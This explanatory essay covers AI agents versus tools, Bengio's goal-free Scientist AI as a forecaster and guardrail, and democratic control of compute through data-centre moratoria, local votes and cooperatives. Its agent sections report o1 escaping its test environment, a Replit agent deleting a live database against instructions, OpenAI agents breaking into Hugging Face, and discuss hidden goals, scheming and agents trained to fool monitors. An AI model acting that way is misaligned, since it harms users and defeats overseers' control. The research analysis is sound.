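
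### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks the preference for agents is more than a fashion. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents will beat tools because they earn more by not waiting for people and learn better by choosing their own data and computations.

**Earning.** The argument about waiting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI takes 30 minutes to write some code and a programmer takes 30 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total falls only from 60 minutes to 33. If the AI also checks the code, in three minutes, the total falls to six. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets better.

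Branwen illustrates this with chess. At first, grandmasters playing alongside computers chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the machine suggested. By about 2007, human choices increasingly lost games, sometimes through a misplaced click.

Drexler answers this kind of pressure by arguing that, although machines will take over fast, tactical decisions such as steering a missile or trading shares, a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. In Branwen's account, chess passed through this stage, but it didn't last. However, everyone agrees what counts as winning at chess, whereas a city deciding between a hospital and a railway needs people to say what they want. Most office work is somewhere between these two cases.

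McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Productivity figures show a similar gap. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent and downloads not correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Amdahl's law would give roughly these results if coding were 36 per cent of the work behind a release:

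1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3.

The calculation is crude, because more activity doesn't necessarily mean more speed. If it is even roughly right, companies have a strong incentive to automate testing and reviewing too, as Branwen would predict. But the downloads suggest that people may not want much more software, which would be another limit.

Agents also still need human help quite often. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. On this evidence, Branwen is right that companies want autonomous agents, but too early in expecting that they can have them. None of these figures compares the profit from an agent with that from a good tool for the same job, which would be the direct test.

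The argument about learning is that a learner that chooses its next test needs far less data than one that has to accept whatever it gets. For example, someone might want to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 100 a plastic starts to melt. Testing every degree takes about 100 tests. Testing at 50, then at 25 or 75 depending on the result, and halving the range each time, takes seven.

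Branwen applies this to nearly every part of machine learning. A model can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and how to design its successor. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool, since the agent can choose not to act when acting wouldn't help.

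Later developments support the claim about training. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 became much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and its developers reward the ones that work. But this doesn't show that the finished product has to be an agent. AlphaFold is still a tool, even though it uses three techniques that are on Branwen's list or close to it. It concentrates on selected parts of its input, runs its output through the network again and learned partly from its own predictions.

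People can also carry out tests that a tool recommends. In the melting example, this would mean waiting for a person seven times. Much of an agent's advantage in learning is therefore speed. People can't carry out the millions of choices in a training run, but such runs can take place inside a simulation or a sealed computer.

The harder problem is whether this kind of training leaves lasting habits. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as they become more effective, whatever their developers intend. It cites a security test in which o1 found that the program it was supposed to attack wasn't running, and got out of its test environment to restart the program. One case doesn't establish a general tendency, but it does suggest that leaving out the "execute" step may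 not be enough. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to train a general system without goals.

Branwen's short proof has a related gap. It assumes that an agent won't act when acting doesn't help, but several recent agents did. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. A year later, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The research group METR (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part.

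### Changing what pays

Such failures cost developers money even without new laws, and for a time they gave OpenAI, a leading seller of agents, a reason to prefer models that couldn't act. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools (software that a model operates, which makes it an agent) after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026).

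Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there". That leaves room for Aguirre's liability rule, which would make risky agents less profitable. Suppose a company can make $50 a year more from each customer by selling an agent instead of a tool, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 per customer each year. If only one victim in five can prove that the company was careless, the company expects to pay $20 and sells the agent. Under strict liability it expects to pay the full $100, so it sells the tool or makes the agent more than twice as safe.

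The rule wouldn't require officials to decide which technologies are good, which was a problem with the proposed taxes on automation. Courts would only need to establish what caused the damage and whether the system qualified for an exemption. The EU has moved partway toward such a rule. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive makes producers of software, including AI, liable for injuries and some property damage without proof of fault. But it covers defective chatbots as well as defective agents, so it gives companies no special reason to prefer tools. Victims also have to show that the product was defective.

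Liability works badly for the largest risks because a company can't pay more than it has. The threat of a trillion-dollar claim therefore deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy. Aguirre accepts that liability can't prevent large-scale harm, which is why he wants licensing to follow.

Self-driving cars show how licensing can change a market for agents. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits for driverless vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded. The state had made an unsafe agent unprofitable, but this benefited a safer agent rather than tools that help human drivers, such as better maps.

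Licensing general agents would probably have the same effect unless the standard was too high for any agent to meet, which is what Aguirre intends. In that case, customers would have an incentive to build the forbidden product themselves. Police can see a driverless car on a public road, but anyone with an open-weight chatbot and a modest amount of software can assemble an agent in private. A licence would bind the large companies, whose agents are the most capable, but it would also have to cover the models that others could turn into agents. The large companies would also object that they have competitors in countries without such a rule.

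## Scientist AI: a general system designed to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks current training methods can give a model goals that nobody chose. Licensing could stop a company from selling general agents, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Bengio wants to train a general system, which he calls Scientist AI, by a different method, so that it understands the world as well as a frontier model but has no goals.

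In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A chess program has a goal in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. They argue that an agent needs all three to be dangerous, so removing any one prevents most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only state probabilities.

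On their account, today's models can pick up goals in two ways. They learn to imitate text written by people, who want to survive and get their way, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like. The results include flattery and, more seriously, deception.

### Theories and answers

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, in ordinary language or a formal one, and gives each a weight. A theory gets more weight if it makes the observed data likely and if it is short. Each extra bit needed to state it halves its weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. The 2025 proposal describes this average in words. In symbols, it is

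P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all theories, and P(theory | data) is a theory's share of the total weight.

Suppose a water company asks whether a new disinfectant will make a pipe joint leak. Theory A holds that only acidity matters, and gives a 1 per cent chance of a leak. Theory B holds that the disinfectant also attacks the solder, and gives 60 per cent. Both fit the existing data equally well, but B takes two more bits to state, so it gets a quarter of A's weight. That makes the shares 0.8 and 0.2, and the answer is

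0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128,

or about 13 per cent. A system that used only its best theory would say 1 per cent. If the company rejects anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of a leak, it would approve the disinfectant on the best theory and reject it on the average. Nearly all the risk comes from a theory that is probably wrong.

Ordinary training does little to prevent overconfidence, because a network that assigns all the probability to one of several equally good explanations scores as well as one that divides it among them.

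The theories also help in choosing what to test. If the company tries the disinfectant on one joint and the joint doesn't leak, B's share falls to about 0.09 and the estimated risk to 6.4 per cent. A second test without a leak lowers the risk to 3.3 per cent, and the company can go ahead. A leak in the first test would have raised the risk to 56 per cent.

Most training data is text, though, in which people lie, guess and repeat one another. A model trained to predict it outputs what a person would probably write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes converting the data before training. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website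 becomes the fact that the society made the claim. The system must then treat the claim being true as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Users can later ask whether the claim is true, instead of what people say about it.

The 2026 paper lists what this conversion must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm. In fields with few direct measurements, the method also relies on the assumption that the truth is the simplest explanation of what many sources say. This assumption is doubtful for popular myths, and Bengio and colleagues accept that it needs testing.

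### Keeping goals out of training

The main safeguard is that training uses a fixed set of data and ignores the effects of the system's answers. The 2026 paper calls this consequence invariance. Suppose a developer published several models' forecasts about banks and kept the models whose forecasts came true. A model that started a panic by predicting a bank's failure would do well, so the developer would unintentionally select for the ability to start panics. Scientist AI may learn that a forecast could start a panic, but training must never reward it for starting or preventing one.

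Developers may add later events to the data for a future model, but they may not choose between versions based on the effects of each version's answers. Taken strictly, this rule would stop a company from keeping the version its customers liked best, which is how software companies usually improve their products.

The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. Given the data and the starting weights, every consistent question has only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system couldn't slant its answers.

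### Three uses

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to help with scientific research by proposing theories and choosing the experiments that would best tell them apart. People would carry out the experiments. They think a narrow version, trained for one field, may be enough for much of this work. Such a version would be similar to AlphaFold.

A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for another AI, estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Its estimate would average over possible meanings of the rules as well. If a ban on damaging customers' data might cover old backups, an agent could exploit the narrower reading, but the guardrail's estimate would include the chance that the broader one is right. The guardrail would have to be very accurate to be usable. If an agent proposed a million actions, 100 of them harmful,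 a guardrail that judged 99 per cent of each kind correctly would stop 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

The third use is research on AI safety. People could ask the system whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. A system without goals would have no reason to hide a back door in the new agent's design, as an ordinary agent might.

Two of these uses assume that someone will build powerful agents anyway. A company could buy the guardrail and otherwise carry on as before, so that use is easier to sell but less of an alternative to the present path.

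### What LawZero has so far

On 3 June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the design, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that it began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Its early backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. By January 2026 the Gates Foundation was also supporting it, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

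If LawZero paid no salaries, its launch money would rent 15 million GPU-hours at $2 each. That is two and a half times Apertus's main training run, but only about 3 per cent of a run the size of Grok 4's. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. He says a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it checks, so its cost would rise with the cost of agents. A shared public laboratory would be an obvious place to train it.

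Neither of the two papers that set out the design reports training a Scientist AI. The first is a research plan, and the second consists of definitions, proofs and informal arguments, leaving experiments to future work.

Researchers have tested some of the components. Generative flow networks, which learn to produce theories in proportion to each theory's weight, have inferred causal models from data. When Bengio and colleagues wrote their proposal, people had tried this only with short theories in particular fields. In 2026, Bengio and five colleagues reported that language models can recognise noise added to their internal activity, but that experiment used existing models and didn't test the Scientist AI design.

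In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models for use as guardrails. The full design requires training a new model from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may already have acquired their drives.

Infobae quotes Bengio as saying he is very convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, although he had felt desperate three years earlier. But he also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

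### Could it acquire goals anyway?

A network might come to pursue a goal that its training never rewards. If it answered accurately during training and slanted its answers later, it would be hard to distinguish from an honest network.

The 2025 proposal replies that hidden goals would be at a disadvantage, because ten extra bits of instructions cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024 and scheming would use computation that the network needs for its predictions. This isn't very reassuring, because a system that predicts people well has to model how they plan and deceive, so it would already have much of what it needs to scheme. A hidden goal could also be in the network that does the approximating, where the penalty on long theories doesn't apply.

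The 2026 paper has a better argument. Serious harm would usually take many false answers that fit together, and very few of the ways to be wrong have that pattern. The main theorem states that

chance that training produces a dangerous system ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when randomly initialised networks are grouped by how badly they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

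LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, and the result depends almost entirely on those conditions. The theorem assumes that C has a limit, and its proof is a few lines of algebra. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in training points towards harm, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Sampling random networks won't find R either, because they almost never perform as well as a trained one.

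They illustrate R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm, it might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A guardrail that misunderstood how teenagers talk about self-harm might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. A 1 per cent chance of the misunderstanding would then mean a 1 per cent chance of all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues would count such a system as dangerous and expect it to be rare. The safety case is weakest at this estimate of rarity, which they concede can fail if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect training performance.

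The system's explanations provide another check. For a considered answer, it would list the statements it relied on and a probability for each, and a person could look for a faulty step. This check can't reveal beliefs that the network never puts into words, a problem that the 2026 paper, by its own account, only partly solves.

### Answers that change the world

An honest forecast can still affect what happens. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is 5 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance if the forecast is 90 per cent, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so whoever chooses between them largely determines whether the bank fails.

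Under the 2025 proposal, the system would be asked what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This gives a single forecast, but it may become wrong once people read it. The 2026 paper instead leaves the choice of forecast to ordinary program code around the predictor. The code would follow a rule, such as publishing whichever accurate forecast is less likely to lead to harm. This rule would still steer the outcome, but people would write it and an auditor could read it.

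The guardrail could also withhold the forecast. The paper assumes that withholding it is safe, which may be false for a doctor in an emergency, and says that such cases need separate analysis.

### Turning it back into an agent

Bengio and colleagues point out that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent, much as they can a chatbot, by repeatedly asking it what somebody with a certain goal would do next and carrying out the answers. The owner of such an agent would at least have chosen its goal, and Bengio and colleagues suggest this approach, with guardrails, as a starting point for safer agents. But they also warn that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of AI that has its own goals. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so an effective plan may include them even if the system that wrote it has no goals.

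Their remedy is to have a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers, to keep the system secure, and to rely on laws and treaties for the rest. But anyone with a copy of the weights could run the system without the check, and many people would have a reason to do so because agents have a commercial advantage. A powerful Scientist AI would therefore be a poor candidate for the fully open release that many supporters of public AI want, even though LawZero promotes AI as a global public good.

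### Too many theories

Nobody can calculate the average exactly. There are roughly 10³⁰ possible strings of a hundred bits, which is only about a dozen typed characters. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years.

The inference machine would therefore be a neural network that approximates the average. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. However many the network finds, it could still miss others. If it missed theory B, it would put the risk from the disinfectant at 1 per cent with full confidence, which is the mistake averaging was supposed to prevent.

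They would start the search with all the theories that human scientists have already proposed, set stricter limits where the network's estimates are uncertain, and let it decline to answer. These precautions help when the uncertainty shows up in the network's estimates, but not when the search has missed a danger entirely. The approximation should approach the correct average as computing power grows, but neither paper works out how much is needed.

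### What would show that it works?

The 2026 paper suggests a test that the design could fail. Researchers would train many systems from different random starting points, group those that do about equally well on the training objective, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous systems would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one training run in 1,000 produces a dangerous system, researchers would need about 3,000 runs that produced none, and a reliable way to recognise a dangerous system. At $10,000 per run, this would cost $30 million, as much as LawZero had at its launch, and each run would use less than a thousandth of the computing time that Apertus needed. At nearly $1 billion per run, it would be unaffordable, so evidence about frontier systems would have to come from trends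 among smaller ones.

A more informative experiment would train pairs of systems with the same data and computing power, one in the usual way and one as a Scientist AI, at several sizes. The design would look promising at scale if, as the systems grew, Scientist AI continued to

- predict new events about as well as its twin, with events that it rates at 10 per cent happening about a tenth of the time
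- answer accurately when a false answer would bring about something that a goal-seeking system might want, such as avoiding deletion
- catch harmful actions by agents as capable as itself, including agents trained to fool it.

Scientist AI may well fall behind on the first, because the twin could use reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. If the gap widened with size, Scientist AI would also become too weak to check the best agents.

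The 2026 paper mentions a cheaper experiment, which is to continue training an existing language model with the new objective and the converted data. The resulting model could keep some of the old one's drives, so the experiment wouldn't show that the full design is safe. But it could show whether the method makes a model more honest and better at reasoning, and a government could reasonably ask for that evidence before paying for a larger run.

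## Who decides what computing power is built and used for

A Scientist AI the size of Grok 4 would need nearly half a billion GPU-hours, and somebody would have to decide that this was a better use of the chips than building another general agent. The companies that own or rent the chips now make almost all such decisions, and campaigners for democratic control want to change that.

### Access, ownership and authority

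Access to compute means being allowed to run something on it. Ownership means holding the legal title, and authority means being able to decide what gets built or what runs. It's possible to have any one of these without the other two:

- Access. A researcher with time on NAIRR, the US programme for sharing computing power, can run experiments, but owns none of the machines and has no vote on who gets time next.
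- Ownership. The Swiss public owns the Alps supercomputer through the state, but most Swiss people can't log in to it, and they don't choose its projects.
- Authority. In November 2026 voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves the right to approve or reject any development costing more than $450 million on a proposed data-centre site. They won't own the data centre or get any computing time from it.

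A government that promises democratic AI may therefore deliver only access, which is the easiest of the three to give and to take back.

### Why compute can be governed

A chip is a physical object in a particular building, unlike a model or an algorithm, which anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, though some have held up better than others.

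- Detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it's hard to hide. This has held for buildings, since developers have to apply for power and permits. It's less true of what happens inside them.
- Excludable. An owner or a government can keep someone away from chips. This has weakened somewhat. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Most developers also rent chips remotely, so excluding them depends on cloud companies checking their customers.
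- Quantifiable. Engineers can count chips and operations. They still can, but the count for a training run says less about what the model can do than it did in 2024, because newer models also improve by computing for longer on each question.
- Produced by a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre AI chips, TSMC made nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines TSMC needs. Design has become less concentrated, as Google now supplies its own chips to other AI developers. Manufacturing has changed much less, and Google's chips come from TSMC too.

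Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules, but don't say that voters will have any part in this. A governor, a chip company or a dictator can use the same properties.

Democratic decisions can bind in several places, and each has its own way round.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they can refuse | How to get round it |
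| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid connection or permit | Regulators, sometimes on a governor's orders | Power, or permission to build or pollute | Generate power on site, or build outside the regulator's area |
| Local vote | Residents of a town or county | A site, or all sites above some size | Build next door, stay under the limit, or rely on an earlier approval |
| Moratorium | A governor, state legislators or Congress | New large data centres for a time | Use existing ones, or build in another state or country |
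| Licence for a training run | A national regulator | A run above a set amount of computation | Train abroad, or reach the same ability with less computation |
| Allocation board | Appointed experts and public members | Time on a shared machine | Rent chips elsewhere |
| Cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | A customer, a use or an expansion | Leave and use a private cloud |

### The Texas pause

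Texas has the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States. By August 2026 large users had asked to draw 474 gigawatts from the state's main grid, more than five times its record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. Many of these projects will never be built, but the grid operator, ERCOT, can't easily tell which.

On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every project in the queue before connecting any more data centres. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), developers had to disclose their owners, financing, tax breaks, power and water use, and measures to protect neighbours. ERCOT postponed its study of how much power each project in the first group could receive.

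The threat of refusal got most projects to respond. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that when the commission had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, only 28 replied. Under Abbott's order, a project that didn't cooperate would lose its chance of a connection. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that by 5 November ERCOT had responses from 93 per cent of 465 projects.

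The order did less to stop construction. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers that projects there, and projects that generate all their own power, might be exempt. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as the remaining workaround and says companies were building them near rural communities. An order meant to protect the grid could therefore result in some people living near both a data centre and its power station.

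On 21 September Abbott closed part of this gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres too, with no fixed end date, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). Gas generators generally need air-pollution permits. Despite the halt, campaigners noticed in October that some construction permits were still being issued. The regulator said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

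On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Later that month Abbott's office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the regulator began processing permits again, though ERCOT didn't plan to report its findings until 10 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a Politico report that SpaceX had already received an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. Hinojosa takes office in January, so some developers may have only a few weeks to get approval before the next pause.

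### New York, Maine and Congress

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres using 50 megawatts or more, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and educational facilities, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium the month before. Hochul's office said the bill was complicated and needed more work, and she issued an executive order instead.

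New York gave up fairly little by passing its moratorium. AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that the state hadn't attracted the largest data centres. It had 148 data centres of all sizes and only six more in planning in February, according to figures in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). Maine's governor had more to lose. She vetoed a moratorium that legislators passed in April because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

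New York's threshold also leaves room for serious AI work. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site just under 50 megawatts can run about 35,000 of them. That is enough to repeat the main Apertus training run in

6 million GPU-hours ÷ 35,000 chips ≈ 171 hours,

or about a week. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 19 months at the same efficiency, which is too slow for a company trying to stay at the frontier. Newer chips would shorten both.

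The federal proposal goes much further. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, the halt would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that explicitly lifted it. That legislation would have to address matters such as federal oversight of AI systems, jobs lost to automation and electricity bills.

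When Congress can't agree on an AI law, present law lets companies keep building, but the bill would require them to stop. The industry would therefore want Congress to pass an AI law. It would probably lobby for a weak one, but even a weak law might be more than Congress would otherwise pass.

The Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance and reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said it would hand the lead in AI to China. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium would slow essential online services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

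Support has grown since then. Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress* lists Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, among those calling for a national moratorium. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But the bill hadn't passed either chamber, and President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto it.

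### Forty-one local votes

Local voters have been far more willing than Congress to restrict data centres. On 3 November people in ten states voted on 41 local measures, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. If a campaign group's estimate that it cites is even roughly right, local campaigners won despite being outspent by about 100 to 1 by technology companies and their allies.

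Capital B overstates the winning votes by describing nearly all of them as bans or halts to every planned facility. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts only five full bans. Another 12 were partial bans, often on large data centres only, and three Maine communities adopted six-month moratoria. Nine of the 40 results were on non-binding measures, which only advise officials. These include every measure in Illinois, among them the one in Joliet, where nearly 80 per cent of voters favoured restrictions.

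The binding measures differ in how long they last and who makes later decisions. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The Kansas ban gives residents more certainty than Grove City's rule, which lets them judge each proposal. But the ban would also block a data centre that most residents had come to want, unless they organised another vote.

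State law often protects the rights of developers who already have approval, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* advises developers to confirm these rights. It also says that limits on new building may make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners will face less competition and can charge higher rents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have many data centres, so voters who support such limits to restrain the largest companies may protect them from new competitors.

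### Licences for large training runs

A planning board decides whether a data centre can be built, while a licence would let a regulator decide whether a developer may train a particular model there. No Western government currently requires such a licence, although Sam Altman asked the US Senate for something similar in 2023 and Aguirre's plan depends on it.

Existing rules mostly require companies to disclose information. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of very large training runs and share the results of safety tests, but it didn't let officials block a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can restrict the sale of such a model, but the developer doesn't need permission to train it. New York's RAISE Act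 is mainly about transparency, and Governor Kathy Hochul is setting up an office to receive reports of serious safety incidents.

Sastry and colleagues discuss stronger methods. Chip makers could limit how fast chips communicate with one another, which would make it harder to combine thousands of them for one large run. Control over a large cluster could also be split, so that a run would start only if several parties approved, one of which could be a public body. Engineers would first have to build a lock that the cluster's owner couldn't remove.

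Any fixed limit on training also becomes easier to get round as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take

10²⁷ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁶

in three years, well under Aguirre's cap. A regulator could lower the cap each year, but after enough years it would apply to universities. And some dangerous systems, like the drug-design model that produced nerve agents, never needed much computation.

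### Boards and cooperatives

An allocation board would decide who gets time on a shared computer. NAIRR's planners gave this job to government agencies and scientific reviewers. California has come closer to giving the public a role. The law that set up CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster, reserves three of the 14 places in the cluster's planning group for labour organisations and three for public-interest representatives such as consumer advocates. These members are helping to design the cluster but may have no say in who uses it.

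Public members would bring different priorities. A scientific panel might rank a slightly better protein model above a speech recogniser for a language with few speakers, and a panel that included some of those speakers might not. But a board can only refuse access to computing power it controls, and an applicant with money can rent chips from a private cloud instead. The board's decisions therefore bind mainly applicants who can't afford to rent.

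Boards would matter more if they also controlled some private compute. B Cavello has suggested reserving 20 per cent of each data centre for public uses. At a 50-megawatt site, that would provide 7,000 chips, or about 61 million GPU-hours a year, ten times as many as the main Apertus training run used.

In a cooperative, the users own the machine and elect the people who run it, so they have access, ownership and authority. The obstacle is money, since 10,000 members paying $100 each could rent only 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, a twelfth of what Apertus needed. That would pay for a narrow tool but not a general model.

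Americans have used cooperatives for expensive infrastructure before. In the 1930s private companies wouldn't run power lines to most farms, so farmers formed electric cooperatives with low-interest federal loans. Hundreds still operate. A computing cooperative could use similar loans, but its members would have to borrow again sooner, because an AI chip lasts perhaps six years and a power line lasts for decades.

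### Being consulted

Most public participation in AI is advisory. In early 2024 Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss AI in the EU. No official had to follow their recommendations. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should obey, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers. The participants influenced that model more directly than most voters influence a law, but they couldn't make Anthropic use their rules in its products.

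A citizens' assembly of this kind has an advantage over a local ballot because its members hear from experts and opponents before they decide, so they can consider what a data centre is for as well as how much water it uses. An assembly's advice can also lead to a binding decision. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the government held a referendum the following year in which voters approved the change. A state could do the same with computing power by promising in advance to hold a vote on whatever an assembly proposed. Without such a promise, officials can ignore the advice without consequence, and companies can cite the consultation as evidence that they listened.

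### How far public compute is from self-government

Users could also write the rules themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had run for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. She found eight principles that the systems that lasted tended to share, such as clear rules on who belongs, monitoring, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Garrido-Merchán applies these to five layers of AI (data, compute, models, knowledge and energy), which gives a 40-cell grid for classifying AI projects.

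Garrido-Merchán rates a typical public computing programme as strong on monitoring and legal recognition, but weak on collective choice, the principle that most people affected by the rules can help change them. NAIRR fits this description, since researchers can apply for computing time but Congress and the agencies write the rules. By his definition, a commons runs on rules that its community gives itself, not on "top-down statutory command", so NAIRR arguably isn't a commons at all.

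The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) could move closer to democratic control without much money. Its users could elect a council with the power to change how it divides up computing time, hear appeals, and warn teams that waste their share before cutting them off. Researchers would then govern themselves, but a patient whose hospital records train a model, or a resident who lives beside the data centre, would still have no vote.

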